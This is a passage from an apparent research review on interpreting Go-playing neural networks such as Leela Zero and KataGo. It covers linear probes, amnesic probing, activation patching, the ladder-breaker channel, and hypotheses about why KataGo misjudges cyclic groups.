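Yang and colleagues also altered the model's internal representations and measured how its predictions changed, a kind of experiment that Tomlin and colleagues left to others. A clear effect would be evidence that the model uses the information the probes detect. The abstract doesn't give the size of the effect or mention a comparison with random changes of the same size. That comparison would be needed because any large enough disturbance can change a model's move.

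Even strong results from this model might not carry over to self-play engines. In a life-and-death problem, the correct move depends directly on eyes and liberties, so a model trained to predict it would benefit from encoding them. Most moves in a full game depend less on whether a particular group survives. The model's use of attention would also make its results for each layer hard to compare with those from Leela Zero.

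### Wu's pictures of single channels

Years before these studies, Wu found information resembling status without training a probe. In December 2017, he added global pooling to the policy head of a small network trained only to predict human moves. Sixteen channels fed the pooling layer, and he drew the activations of each one as a picture of the board in various positions. He could interpret nearly all of them:

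| What the channels responded to | Number of channels |
|---|---|
| Stage of the game, judged from nearby stones, settled groups and unfinished borders | 4 |
| The last move or the one before it | 5 |
| A ko worth fighting over | 1 |
| Urgent areas, for example around weak groups | 4 |
| Areas that the player to move controls | 1 |
| Areas that the opponent controls | 1 |

Pictures from a later version of the network included a rough map of territory, from which Wu judged that the network had identified a white group in the upper right as dead. The training data contained no labels for territory or status, so predicting moves was apparently enough for the network to learn something related to both.

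In a comment on *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, Wu cited these pictures in answering whether Leela Zero calculates territory at the end of a game. He thought it almost certainly does, but expected an estimate adjusted for uncertainty instead of an exact count. He also noted that his earlier network wasn't a plain residual network, so the pictures are only indirect evidence about Leela Zero.

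Looking at a single channel avoids the risk that a probe's trained weights have learned the concept themselves. But Wu named the channels after seeing the pictures and reported no score for how often they were right, and a person who expects to see territory may overlook positions where the map is wrong. This method also misses any concept spread over several channels, which a linear probe can combine.

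A researcher could easily turn the pictures into a measurement by averaging the territory channel over the points of each group. Using that average as a score, they could calculate the AUC for dead groups against living ones. This needs no training, and the result would be comparable with a linear probe's AUC on the same layer.

The ko channel comes closest to a test of whether the network uses what it encodes. It activated after a player had just taken a ko, and the network then proposed a ko threat far away on the board. When there was no ko, the network didn't suggest such moves. This pattern is consistent with the channel influencing the moves, but Wu didn't report changing the channel to check.

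KataGo's ownership head now outputs a territory map directly. Leela Zero has no such head, so *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* estimated its ownership values by having it play a position out 200 times, with 20 visits per move, and averaging the scored results. A probe on Leela Zero could use these averages as labels to test whether a self-play network builds a map like the one Wu saw.

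### KataGo and Leela Zero

As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published a probe of KataGo or Leela Zero for the liberties, atari, eyes or life-and-death status of individual chains. The best-known study of Leela Zero's internals, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, is about ladders.

Wang and colleagues compared the activations of each main convolutional layer in KataGo on pairs of positions. One position in each pair had a cyclic group, and in the other they had broken the ring by changing very few stones. They kept the liberty counts, the status of every stone and the best next moves the same within each pair. The comparison can therefore show how the layers respond to the ring, but it can't show where KataGo encodes liberties or status.

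The newest work on atari tests a model's answers instead of its activations. *Recognizing Atari and Assessing Sente* reuses the comments that Tomlin and colleagues collected, adds labels computed from the rules, and fine-tunes LoGos, a language model for Go, on both. The test contains 1,000 pairs of positions that differ in the location of one stone. A certain move is an atari in only one position of each pair.

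The model was right about both positions in only 14.6% of the pairs. In 58.1% it answered "atari" both times. It recognised 72.7% of the real ataris but correctly rejected only 40.4% of the moves that looked similar. The researchers suggest that it reacts to shapes around chains with few liberties without checking whether exactly one liberty is left. A linear probe could make the same mistake and still have a high AUC on ordinary positions, where most chains have plenty of liberties, so pairs like these would make a good test set for a probe.

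Recognition also got worse as the threatened chain grew. The model identified 69.8% of ataris on chains of two stones, 64.9% on chains of three, 63.3% on chains of four and 58.0% on chains of five or more. The last figure comes from 119 positions, so it could easily be off by nine points either way. The decline matches what Wu said about large groups, but a language model that reads the game as text may fail for different reasons than a convolutional network.

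In the table, scores for the two networks that Tomlin and colleagues probed appear in the order imitation network, ELF OpenGo.

| Concept | Network | Layer | Score | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eye, by rule | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo | Early | AUC at least about 0.92 and 0.96, calculated from the averages | Moderate: a simple rule gives the label, which may cover the whole board |
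| Ladder move, by rule | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo | Early for rule-based labels overall | AUC at least about 0.84 and 0.92; lowest of the four labels | Weak for ladders, since the label ignores whether they work |
| "Atari" in a comment | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo | Middle to late for most words | AUC 0.69 and 0.73 | Weak for atari on the board |
| "Eye" in a comment | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo | Middle to late for most words | AUC 0.67 and 0.73 | Weak; the rule-based label is better evidence |
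| "Alive" and "life" in a comment | Imitation network and ELF OpenGo | Middle to late for most words | AUC 0.63 and 0.67 for "alive", 0.62 and 0.63 for "life" | Very weak for status, since "not alive" also counts |
| Liberties, eyes and status | Transformer of Yang and colleagues | Not stated in the abstract | Not stated in the abstract | Unclear: interventions reported without effect sizes |
| Territory, including a dead group | Wu's move-predicting network | Convolution before a pooling layer | None | Suggestive: a few pictures |
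| Liberties, atari, eyes and status of single chains | KataGo and Leela Zero | None | None | No published probe found |

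## Testing whether the network uses what the probe reads

A probe for eyes could score 0.98 on Leela Zero even if the information it reads never affected a move. The probe finds a combination of channels that correlates with eyes, but later blocks may combine those channels differently or not respond to that information at all. For instance, a channel that responds to weak groups also carries some information about eyes, and a probe will use it whether or not the network represents eyes separately.

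In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) studied BERT, a language model that predicts words from their context. A linear probe on its last layer could tell with 85% accuracy whether a word began a phrase, compared with 59% for always giving the more common answer. When they deleted this information from the activations, BERT's word prediction accuracy stayed at 94%. Across six grammatical properties, the probe's accuracy had almost no correlation with how much deletion harmed word prediction.

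In *Empirical Evaluation of Concept Probing for Game-Playing Agents*, Pálsson and Björnsson (2024) measured how much chess concepts matter by retraining the small network that the engine Stockfish uses to evaluate positions. For each of six concepts, they removed every training position that contained it, trained a new network and had it play 9,000 games against the regular one. Removing positions where only one side had a pair of bishops lowered the network's strength by 21.7 Elo points, and doing the same for a pair of knights lowered it by 10.0, although the probes read both concepts with nearly identical accuracy.

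Across all six concepts, the linear probe's accuracy correlated with importance at 0.69. The correlation rose to 0.83 when Pálsson and Björnsson instead used the drop in its accuracy between the regular network and the retrained one. Six concepts are too few to rank the two methods with confidence, but the bishops and knights are still a counterexample. Retraining would be hard to repeat for eyes in Go, because almost every finished game contains them. It might work for seki, which is rare enough to leave out of the training games.

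The alternative is to keep the trained network, change its activations and see how its output changes. A researcher can delete what the probe reads, increase or decrease it, or replace it with activations from another board position.

### Deleting the direction a probe reads

A linear probe responds to one direction in the activations, given by its weights w. Subtracting the part of the activations a that lies along w leaves the probe with nothing to read:

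a′ = a − ((w · a) / (w · w)) w

In the two-channel example from the first section, w = (2, −1) and a = (1.5, 0.5), so w · a is 2.5 and w · w is 5. The new activations a′ are (0.5, 1), and w · a′ is 0. The probe now gives the same answer for every stone.

One deletion is rarely enough, because a new probe can usually find the concept in the remaining channels. The procedure that Elazar and colleagues call amnesic probing therefore repeats it:

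1. Train a linear probe for the concept on one layer.
2. Remove its direction from the activations.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its direction too.
4. Stop when a new probe does no better than always giving the most common answer.
5. Run the rest of the network on the altered activations and compare its output with the original.

In a Go network, the researcher would make the same subtraction at all 361 points and then measure how often the preferred move changes.

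Deleting anything can worsen a network's performance, so Elazar and colleagues also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. Before any deletion, BERT predicted 94% of words correctly.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, 12 types | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
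| Part of speech, 45 types | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

The first two rows are good evidence that BERT uses parts of speech. The third is weaker evidence, since removing 738 random directions does nearly as much damage. Most Go concepts are yes-or-no labels, for which each round of removal takes out only one direction, so this problem should be smaller for atari or eyes.

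Other problems would be worse in Go. Ataris mostly occur in close fighting, so deleting everything that predicts atari may also delete information about fights. Comparing chains in atari with chains not in atari in equally crowded areas would reduce this problem. The later blocks still receive the positions of the stones, so they may recompute the deleted information. If deleting information about eyes after block 5 has no effect, the researcher should repeat the deletion after several later blocks before concluding that the network doesn't use that information.

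### Pushing activations along the probe

Instead of deleting a reading, a researcher can change it by adding a multiple of the probe's weights:

a′ = a + t w

This raises the probe's score, w · a + b, by t × (w · w). In the example, setting t = 0.5 raises the score from 1.5 to 4 and the probability from 0.82 to 0.98. If the concept is atari, the researcher would make this change at the stones of a chain that is not in atari and check whether the network becomes more likely to rescue it. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) scores such edits by how often the agent's action changes in the intended way.

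The best test of this method on a board game comes from chess. In *Exploring the Limits of Probes for Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models*, Davis, Vasquez Ferrer and Sukthankar (2026) trained a transformer on lists of chess moves, then trained linear probes to read which piece stood on each square. In each test, they pushed the activations away from the probe's direction for the piece the model was about to move, on the square where it stood. If the model uses what the probe reads, it should continue as if that piece were no longer on the square.

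After the edit, the model gave an average of 88.8% of its probability to moves that were legal on the board without the piece. Its preferred move stayed the same in only 0.05% of cases, compared with 98.75% for random edits of the same length, so the effect depended on the edit's direction and not only its size.

Davis and colleagues then made the same edits with sparse autoencoders, networks that rewrite activations as a combination of a few features from a much larger set. They report success rates of 88% for linear probes and 41% for sparse autoencoders, but these figures are average shares of probability, not shares of successful edits. The unedited model also gives 41% of its probability to moves that would be legal without the piece, because it usually considers other moves as well. The sparse autoencoder edits therefore had almost no effect.

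For Go, this favours starting with a plain linear probe, although a transformer that reads move lists differs greatly from a convolutional network that receives the board. The size of the edit also matters. Davis and colleagues made theirs half as long as the (normalised) activations they changed. Much smaller edits did little, and edits ten times as large made the model produce nonsense.

A successful push shows only that later layers respond to the direction when someone changes it. In ordinary games, they may rely mainly on something else.

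### Swapping activations between two boards

Activation patching avoids artificial directions by taking the replacement values from a real position. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, describe the procedure for language models, and it works in the same way for Go:

1. Build two boards that differ in one fact, such as whether a chain is in atari.
2. Run the network on the first board and save its activations.
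3. Run the network on the second board, but overwrite some of its activations with the saved ones.
4. Measure how far the output moves towards the output for the first board.
5. Repeat for other blocks, channels or points.

Patching can reveal only the parts of the network that respond to a difference between the two boards. If the boards differ by one stone, it can't reveal the parts that represent the opening or the score, which both boards share. The result also holds only for the kind of boards tested.

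A researcher should patch in both directions because the results can differ. Suppose two channels both record that a chain is in atari, and either is enough to make the network rescue it. Copying one channel from the quiet board into the atari board changes nothing, because the other channel still triggers the rescue. Copying one channel from the atari board into the quiet board does trigger it. If the network needs both channels, the first copy stops the rescue and the second has no effect. Some networks also contain backup components that take over when another fails. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a case in which backups compensated for about 70% of the lost effect, so a component can be important even if patching it has only a small effect.

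### How Leela Zero judges ladders

Haoxing Du's 2023 study of ladders, *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, is the most detailed use of patching on a Go network. If the defender has a stone on the ladder's path, called a ladder breaker, the chased chain can connect to it and escape, so starting a ladder that runs into one is usually a serious mistake.

Du used the Leela Zero network with 40 blocks and 256 channels, without search. She generated 50 pairs of boards, each with the start of a ladder and Black to move as the attacker. Only one board in each pair had a ladder breaker. She measured the log probability of the move that continues the ladder, which averaged −0.925 without a breaker (equivalent to a probability of 39.7%) and −3.375 with one (3.4%).

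Patching needs a large gap like this. In the forum thread *How LZ reads out ladders*, xela tested seven Leela Zero networks on one position with a working ladder and one with a broken ladder. The table gives the probability each network assigned to the same ladder move.

| Network | Blocks | Working ladder | Broken ladder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 5 | 28% | 29% |
| 57 | 5 | 54% | 57% |
| 91 | 6 | 53% | 54% |
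| 116 | 10 | 50% | 47% |
| 157 | 15 | 88% | 93% |
| 173 | 20 | 78% | 82% |
| 258 | 40 | 97% | 3% |

Only the largest network's output distinguishes the two positions, so a patching experiment on the others would have no output difference to explain. The positions also differ in several stones in the corners, so they aren't a minimal pair like Du's. Another forum user suggested moving the breaker one point at a time to find where the network stops treating it as a breaker, which would be a good addition to any such test.

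Du ran the network on the board without a breaker and patched in activations from the board with one. She measured the effect as

effect = (log p(patched) − log p(no breaker)) / (log p(breaker) − log p(no breaker))

An effect of 0% means the patch changed nothing, and 100% means the network treated the ladder move as if the breaker were there.

She first patched each channel through all the blocks. The effect was below 1% for 104 of the 256 channels, which means that much of the network contributes little. She then used path patching, which changes what one component passes to another while leaving its other connections unchanged. The first ten or so blocks had almost no direct effect on the output, but the first five had a very large effect through later blocks. This suggested that the early blocks compute something about the breaker that the rest of the network uses.

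Most of that information went through channel 118. Patching it in the first five blocks had an effect of 79.9%, and the next most important channel, 244, had an effect of 15.7%. The patch for channel 118 replaces 5 × 361 = 1,805 numbers. Going by the averages, it lowers the probability of the ladder move from 39.7% to

exp(−0.925 − 0.799 × 2.45) ≈ 5.6%

In terms of probabilities, this is about 94% of the way from 39.7% to 3.4%. Both percentages describe the same patch. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, found that the measure used and the way the input is altered can change the conclusions of a patching study, so a Go study should state both before the experiment is run.

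The information also appears early. In one of Du's examples, information about the ladder breaker needs at least four blocks to reach the ladder move, and the channel differs sharply between the two boards by then.

### What channel 118 detects

Although these results make channel 118 look like a ladder detector, it seems to signal something like a defending stone in the ladder's path, whether or not there is a ladder. When Du moved one black stone so that the board no longer contained a ladder, the network's move probabilities changed completely, but the activations in channel 118 were almost identical. Other parts of the network must therefore recognise the ladder itself.

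All of Du's boards contained a ladder, so a probe for "this ladder works" could have scored almost perfectly on channel 118. Patching would have seemed to confirm the name, because the channel does affect the ladder move. Only a board without the supposed concept showed that the name was too broad. The same could happen with eyes, because a channel that also responds to false eyes could still affect the network's moves.

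Du also tried to find out how the network computes channel 118. She traced 154 combinations of block and channel that contribute to it, but together they recovered only 31.5% of the difference between the boards, which is about 40% of the channel's own effect. So how the network builds the signal is still mostly unknown.

The study covers a narrow set of artificial positions. Du used only two starting lengths for the ladder, because the network judged shorter and longer ones much worse. She examined in detail only ladders running from the upper right to the lower left. Two collaborators found a similar early channel for each of the other directions, which makes sense because convolutional networks have to learn each orientation separately. Du patched only from boards with a breaker to boards without one, so a redundant channel could have a different effect in the reverse test.

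The post also mentions preliminary work by Hans Gundlach and Alok Singh on how the network escapes atari, but gives no results. Du recommends positions where playing on the last liberty raises the count from one to three, because an increase from one to two usually means a ladder. Such positions would test whether the network can find a chain of any shape and count its liberties.

### Reading ahead and overruled answers

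Without search, a network can judge difficult life-and-death cases reliably only if it does something like reading ahead. There is good evidence that a chess network does this. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) describes a probe trained on Leela Chess Zero, a transformer-based chess network. The probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% on a network with random weights. Patching the activations on the square where that future move would land lowered the odds of the correct first move much more than patching other squares. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) reports signs of look-ahead up to seven moves.

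However, a network can compute the right answer, use it and still choose another move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) applied Leela Chess Zero's output layers to the activations after each block to see which move the network would choose at that depth. In 8,648 puzzles, the correct move ranked first at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. In these puzzles, probes still read the later moves of the solution with up to 79% accuracy, and patching the representations of those moves still changed the probability of the correct move.

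In these puzzles, the last layers shifted towards safer moves. When Sandmann and colleagues adjusted the activations at a late layer to give less weight to the opponent's threats, the network solved 71.7% of the puzzles. The adjustment also made the network fail some other puzzles, so the preference for safety is useful in general.

A Go network could have the same problem with status. It might correctly represent a group as dead and pass this on to later blocks, while its final output still follows a general rule that large groups live. Patching would then show that the status information affects the move or evaluation, even though the move or evaluation is wrong. Researchers should therefore report how often a patch changes the preferred move or the predicted winner, as well as the percentage effect.

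### A recipe for liberties and eyes

A pair of boards can test whether the network uses liberties. On both, Black has a chain on D4, E4 and F4, and White has stones on D5, E5, F5, D3, E3 and F3. On the first board White also has a stone on G4, so Black's only liberty is C4 and the chain is in atari. Playing there would give it three liberties, as Du recommends. On the second board the extra white stone is on H4 instead, which leaves Black two liberties, C4 and G4. Black moves next on both boards, and the test measures the probability the network gives to C4.

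Both boards have the same number of stones, so a channel that only counts stones can't explain a difference. The researcher should also build longer and bent chains, so that the changed stone is farther from C4. Moving the white stone from H4 to H5 is a control, because it changes the position but leaves Black with two liberties. This pair tests only atari, so the capturing race from the first section is better for larger counts. Black wins that race if the wall has two liberties and loses if it has three.

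One board pair for eyes starts from the corner in the first section after Black has played B1, with black stones on A2, B2, C2, D2, D1 and B1 inside a white wall. Changing the D2 stone to white gives the false-eye corner used earlier to test the labels, where Black is dead. The eight corner points then belong to White instead of Black, a difference of 16 points. If the rest of the board is settled and the score there is close, the corner decides the game, so the output to measure is the value head's prediction. The effect formula stays the same, with the value in place of log p.

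Changing D2 also puts the black stone on D1 in atari, and the network might respond to that. A second set of boards removes the atari by moving White's stone from E1 to F1, but this gives the living group one more liberty than the dead group's main chain, while in the first set the two have the same number. So a channel with a strong effect in both sets is unlikely to be responding only to atari or only to liberties.

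The researcher should keep only pairs where the network's output clearly differs. Jenner and colleagues also chose changes to the board that had a large effect on a strong network but little effect on a weaker one, which helps exclude pairs that a network can solve by recognizing simple shapes. A small Leela Zero network could serve as the weaker one.

It makes sense to patch all the channels at the group's own points first, one block at a time, and then single channels over the whole board, as Du did. Some Leela Zero channels store information one row below the point it concerns, so the patch should include the neighbouring points. The last blocks are less informative to patch, because some of their channels already resemble the final move probabilities and patching them copies the answer.

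To find out whether the network uses what the probe reads, the researcher then swaps only the probe's reading. If a₁ holds the activations on the first board and a₂ those at the same point on the second, the new activations are

a₂′ = a₂ + ((w · a₁ − w · a₂) / (w · w)) w

After this change, the probe gives the same score as on the first board, and the components orthogonal to w stay as they were on the second. For a probe that averages over a chain, the researcher can make the change at every stone in the chain. The control is a change of the same size in a random direction.

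There is no accepted threshold, but a convincing effect should be several times as large as the control's, hold in both directions and appear on shapes the probe never saw in training. The gap between 79.9% and 15.7% in Du's study is a useful standard for a single channel.

| Result | Most likely reading |
|---|---|
| Swapping the probe's reading changes the output, and the controls do not | The network uses what the probe reads |
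| Swapping all channels at the group's points changes the output, but swapping the probe's reading does not | The network uses the difference between the boards in a form the probe misses |
| The control pair, such as H4 and H5, has as large an effect as the real pair | The network responds to nearby stones, not to the liberty count |
| No patch at the group's points changes the output, although the two boards' outputs differ | The information is elsewhere on the board or in a different block |
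| The effect also appears where the shape is present but the concept is absent | The concept's name is too broad, as with channel 118 |

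## Testing whether a group's status is computed locally or globally

Patching can show that a network uses the information it stores at a group's points, but not how that information got there. The network may have computed the group's status from the shapes around each stone, or it may have used information from further away. The word "global" covers two ways of gathering this distant information, which need different tests.

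### Reaching across the board and following a chain

A judgement can be global because it uses distant parts of the board or because it combines information from every part of one chain. Whether a ladder works can depend on a stone in the opposite corner, so the network has to carry information about that stone a long way. To compute that a long chain has exactly two liberties, one at each end, the network has to detect both and represent that they belong to the same chain.

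A network can need far more depth to follow a chain than to cross the board. In a plain residual network, a signal travels up to 1 + 2k points in k blocks, so it can cross the board in 9 blocks. A winding chain of 60 stones has 59 steps from its first stone to its last, so passing a signal from stone to stone takes 29 blocks.

Such a chain can fit in a small area. Suppose it consists of five parallel rows of 11 stones, with a gap between rows, a single stone joining each row to the next, and one more stone at the end. The two ends are ten points apart, so after five blocks the activations at the first stone can depend on the last one. But to detect that the two stones are connected, the network has to follow the rows back and forth. Because a 3 by 3 window also covers diagonal neighbours, a signal could move diagonally at the chain's nine corners, which shortens the path to 50 steps, or 25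 blocks.

| Blocks in a plain network | Steps a signal can travel | Can it cross the board (18 steps)? | Can it follow the 60-stone chain (50 to 59 steps)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 13 | No | No |
| 10 | 21 | Yes | No |
| 20 | 41 | Yes | No |
| 40 | 81 | Yes | Yes |

A 20-block network could still count this chain's liberties at the 30th stone, which signals from both ends can reach in about 15 blocks. The activations at the ends wouldn't hold the full count, so a researcher who probed only an end stone would wrongly conclude that the network can't count the liberties.

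Global pooling removes the limit on how far information can travel across the board, but it does little to help a network follow a single chain. KataGo's newer convolutional blocks help more. Each has four convolutions, so about 15 blocks could carry a signal along a 60-stone chain.

Attention could much further reduce the number of layers needed to carry information across a chain. If each stone's representation already encodes which stones within d steps belong to its chain, one attention layer can copy the same information from the stones at the edge of that range, extending the range to 2d. Starting from d = 1, six layers would cover 64 steps. The architecture allows this method, but training may not produce it.

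### Edits, error plots and larger probes

The most direct test is to change a distant part of the board and see whether the probe's output changes. In the chain of five rows, a researcher could put a white stone on a liberty next to the last black stone and, after each network block, read a liberty probe at the first stone. As a control, the white stone could go about as far away but touch no black stone, which leaves the true liberty count unchanged.

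If the network follows the chain, the probe's reading at the first stone should not fall until roughly block 25. If it falls at block 5 or 6, the network is responding to something simpler, such as how crowded the area is, and the control edit will probably have a similar effect. The probe needs to be read at a single stone for this test, because an average over the chain includes the last stone and would change almost at once.

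Plotting the probe's error by block and chain length tests the same idea on many chains. If liberty counts travel from stone to stone, a probe at the end of a straight chain can be accurate after k blocks only for chains of up to about 1 + 2k stones. That is 7 stones after block 3 and 17 after block 8, so the longest chain on which the probe is accurate should grow by about two stones per block. Chains of more than 19 stones have to bend. Comparing straight and coiled chains of the same length also shows whether the error depends on the length of the chain or on the distance between its ends. If the error grows with length but stops shrinking after the first few blocks, that would suggest the network uses an approximate rule.

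Comparing probes that read different amounts of the board also helps. If a probe at one stone predicts the chain's total liberties as well as a probe that averages over the chain, the network has already combined the counts. If only the average works, different stones may hold different partial counts, which the probe then combines. A researcher can replace a whole-board probe with one that reads a stone's 256 channels and the board-wide average of each channel, which needs only 512 weights. If adding the averages improves a status probe, some of the information about status is in the network's representation of the whole board.

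*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* reports an experiment that is close to a whole-board probe. The researchers trained a new output head on a frozen convolutional network and another on a frozen network with transformer blocks, using about 1.7 million ladders from human games. Each head had to output a number near 1 if the chased stones could escape and near −1 if not, and any answer between −0.5 and 0.5 counted as wrong. The convolutional network scored 59% and the one with transformer blocks scored 80%. Because the networks stayed frozen, the gap reflects what they had already computed, but the test doesn't show where on the board they stored it.

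### Measuring interactions between stones

Locality can also be measured without a probe. In *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game and Let People Learn*, Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2023) removed stones from a board in every possible combination and recorded KataGo's evaluation each time. From these evaluations they calculated how much each set of stones contributes beyond what its members contribute separately.

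Let v be White's advantage, measured as log(p / (1 − p)), where p is White's estimated chance of winning. For two stones A and B, the interaction is

I(A, B) = v(both) − v(only A) − v(only B) + v(neither)

In an invented example, a large white group decides the game, and stones A and B each complete one of its two eyes, at opposite ends. With both stones the group lives and v is 3, a 95% chance of winning. If either or both are missing, the group dies and v is −3. The interaction is 3 + 3 + 3 − 3 = 6. If the network simply added a fixed bonus for each eye, the interaction would be 0. A large interaction between distant stones is therefore a sign that the network combines information about both.

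For larger sets, the formula becomes

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum runs over every subset T of S, |S| and |T| are the numbers of stones in each, and v(T) is the evaluation when only the stones in T remain. Zhou and colleagues call this an AND interaction, because it takes effect only if all the stones are present. They also define an OR interaction, which takes effect if any of them is.

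The number of boards to evaluate doubles with every stone studied, so Zhou and colleagues studied ten stones at a time, five of each colour, which takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 evaluations, and left the others in place. Between 80% and 85% of the interactions were negligible. Most of the important ones involved many stones, but this was partly an artefact. KataGo rarely evaluates boards on which one side has far more stones, and its evaluation levels off on them, which appears in the formula as an interaction among many stones. When they corrected for the imbalance, the interactions among many stones became much weaker.

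The study sorts interactions by the number of stones, not by the distance between them, so testing locality would require extending its method. A researcher would compare the strength of interactions between stones in the same chain with the strength of those between equally distant stones in different chains. Removing stones never leaves a chain without liberties, so the altered boards are legal, although they look unlike real games.

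The value head combines information from the whole board, so an interaction in the final evaluation may arise there rather than along the chain. Replacing v with a probe's reading at one stone and repeating the test at each block would show where the network combines the two ends.

*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* measures dependence by using liberty counts and KataGo's ownership predictions to link chains to each other and to contested areas. These links can help to choose pairs of groups whose fates depend on each other. They can't show how KataGo computes this dependence, because part of the calculation comes from rules the researchers wrote.

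### Counting by passing messages

Wu has proposed a mechanism for counting liberties in which each stone receives a running total from its neighbour, adds its own liberties and passes the result on. A convolutional network could do this with one set of channels for each direction. For example, a stone that has one liberty of its own and receives a total of three from its eastern neighbour passes four to the west.

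Take a straight line of five stones. Let ℓᵢ be the number of liberties next to stone i, and let all totals start at zero. At each step, every stone updates

eastward total at i = ℓᵢ + eastward total at i − 1

and does the same for the westward total, using stone i + 1. If the five stones have 1, 0, 2, 0 and 1 liberties, the totals after five steps are:

| | Stone 1 | Stone 2 | Stone 3 | Stone 4 | Stone 5 |
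|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own liberties | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Eastward total | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Westward total | 4 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Sum of the totals, minus own liberties | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

Every stone now has the correct count, 4, and further steps change nothing, because the end stones have no neighbour to add more. The method also works for branching chains, as long as there is only one route between any two stones. (Bent chains have the separate problem of liberties that two stones share.)

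A cyclic group has two routes between any two stones. Suppose 16 black stones form the outline of a 5 by 5 square, and only one of them has a liberty, so the whole chain is in atari. The same rule now keeps sending totals round the ring. After 16 steps the clockwise total at every stone is 1, which is correct. After 32 steps it is 2, because it includes the same liberty twice. A 40-block network has 80 convolutions in its blocks, and 80 steps carry the count round the ring five times. The clockwise total is then 5, so a chain in atari appears to have five liberties. The anticlockwise total is wrong in the same way, and adding the two roughly doubles the error.

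A real network could learn to stop adding in its later convolutions, because each convolution has its own weights. But the error can appear after only half a lap around the loop. The stone opposite the liberty is eight steps from it in both directions, so it receives a count of 1 from each side and adds them to get 2. This can't happen in a line of stones, because a liberty at another stone always lies on one side only.

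To count correctly, the messages would have to include where each liberty came from or which parts of the ring they had already passed through. Wu argues that this takes more of the network's capacity, is harder to learn and would almost never be useful. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games. Small rings, like the stones around a single-point eye, cause no trouble, because a few layers are enough to cover the whole shape and such shapes are extremely common.

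The same mechanism would explain why Wu expects networks to count one eye twice. Suppose a ring of stones has one real eye and nowhere to make another. Information about that eye reaches the opposite side of the ring from both the left and the right. A network that adds the two signals there would count two eyes and classify the ring as alive.

In 2023 Wu was more than 70% confident that this account is qualitatively right, though he said the details could be wrong and other effects might contribute. He had not traced the totals through a network's channels. The hypothesis rests on what convolutions can easily learn and on how engines evaluate whole positions.

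The liberty version is harder to apply to KataGo, because its liberty planes would label a ring in atari correctly and the network would have to go wrong despite that input. A miscount of eyes, or of more than three liberties, is more plausible for KataGo than the atari example, which fits Leela Zero better.

### What happens when someone breaks the ring

If the loop itself causes the mistake, opening it should restore a correct evaluation even when nothing else changes. Wu edited many positions that KataGo misjudged and found that opening the loop did correct the evaluation. His comparisons include rings around a surrounded group and positions in which the outer stones still surround the group but don't connect into a loop. KataGo consistently misjudged the rings, whether their liberties were outside or shared with the group inside, and evaluated the others correctly.

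These edits also count against the alternative explanation that KataGo fails because some of the liberties lie inside the ring. According to Wu, KataGo solves other life-and-death problems with interior liberties as long as there is no large loop.

Wang and colleagues looked for the cause inside the network, using the activation comparison mentioned earlier. They ran a 40-block, 256-channel KataGo network without search on three pairs of closed and broken rings. In a fourth pair, a control, the ring was already broken on both boards.

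| Pair | Change between the two boards | Cyclic group | Activations at layer 26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position built by hand | Two adjacent stones change colour | Dead | Strong difference in a few channels |
| Game between a researcher and KataGo | One stone changes colour | Dead | Strong difference in the same channels |
| Position based on a game against the trained adversary | One stone moves by one point | Alive | Same channels, but fainter |
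| Control from the same game | The latest move changes | Broken on both boards | Nothing unusual in those channels |

Two channels stood out, M4 and K15, which Wang and colleagues named for their positions in the image of all 256 channels. Their activations changed over the whole board, not only along the ring. Earlier layers showed no comparable change, except for a few whose overall differences were small. Layer 26 comes after about 25 of the 40 blocks, so a signal could have travelled about 50 steps by then, enough to go all the way around most rings.

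They also compared nine versions of the network from different points in its training. The last two had trained on positions with cyclic groups, as a defence. On a ring from a real game, these two differed from the original far more than the other versions did, including two that were newer than the original but had not had this training. The difference was small up to about layer 11 and became pronounced around layers 21 and 22. At layer 26, retraining and breaking the ring changed the same channels in similar ways.

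This supports the idea that the loop matters, but it's weak evidence for message passing. A channel that holds a running liberty count should change mostly on the ring's own stones. A change across the entire board looks more like a judgement about the whole position, such as who is winning, which KataGo's global pooling can add at every point. Breaking the dead rings shifted the evaluation sharply, so channels that only encode the expected result would change too. This reading also fits the findings that the sign of the difference depended on whose turn it was and that the effect was fainter for the ring that was alive. Wang and colleagues caution that these channels may not be the root cause.

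Patching would help separate cause from consequence. If copying the two channels from the broken ring into the closed one corrects the evaluation, while copying the activations of the ring's own stones from earlier blocks doesn't, the mistake probably arises late and not from a count along the ring. A second comparison could use ordinary positions without rings in which one stone reverses the expected winner. If M4 and K15 change just as much there, they probably encode the evaluation.

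KataGo also misjudges large groups that aren't rings. Partway through training, the adversary often beat KataGo playing without search by capturing large groups with few liberties, and most of these groups weren't cyclic. The message-passing rule should count such groups correctly if the network is deep enough. So the network's liberty counting probably has other weaknesses too, such as mishandling the kos and threatened stones that surrounded many of these groups.

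Wang and colleagues also suspect that KataGo treats a ring with one stone missing as if it were closed. On a strict reading of Wu's rule, the gap should stop the count from going around the ring. But the stones on either side can often connect when necessary, and a network that evaluates groups instead of chains may pass its totals across the gap.

### The transformer objection

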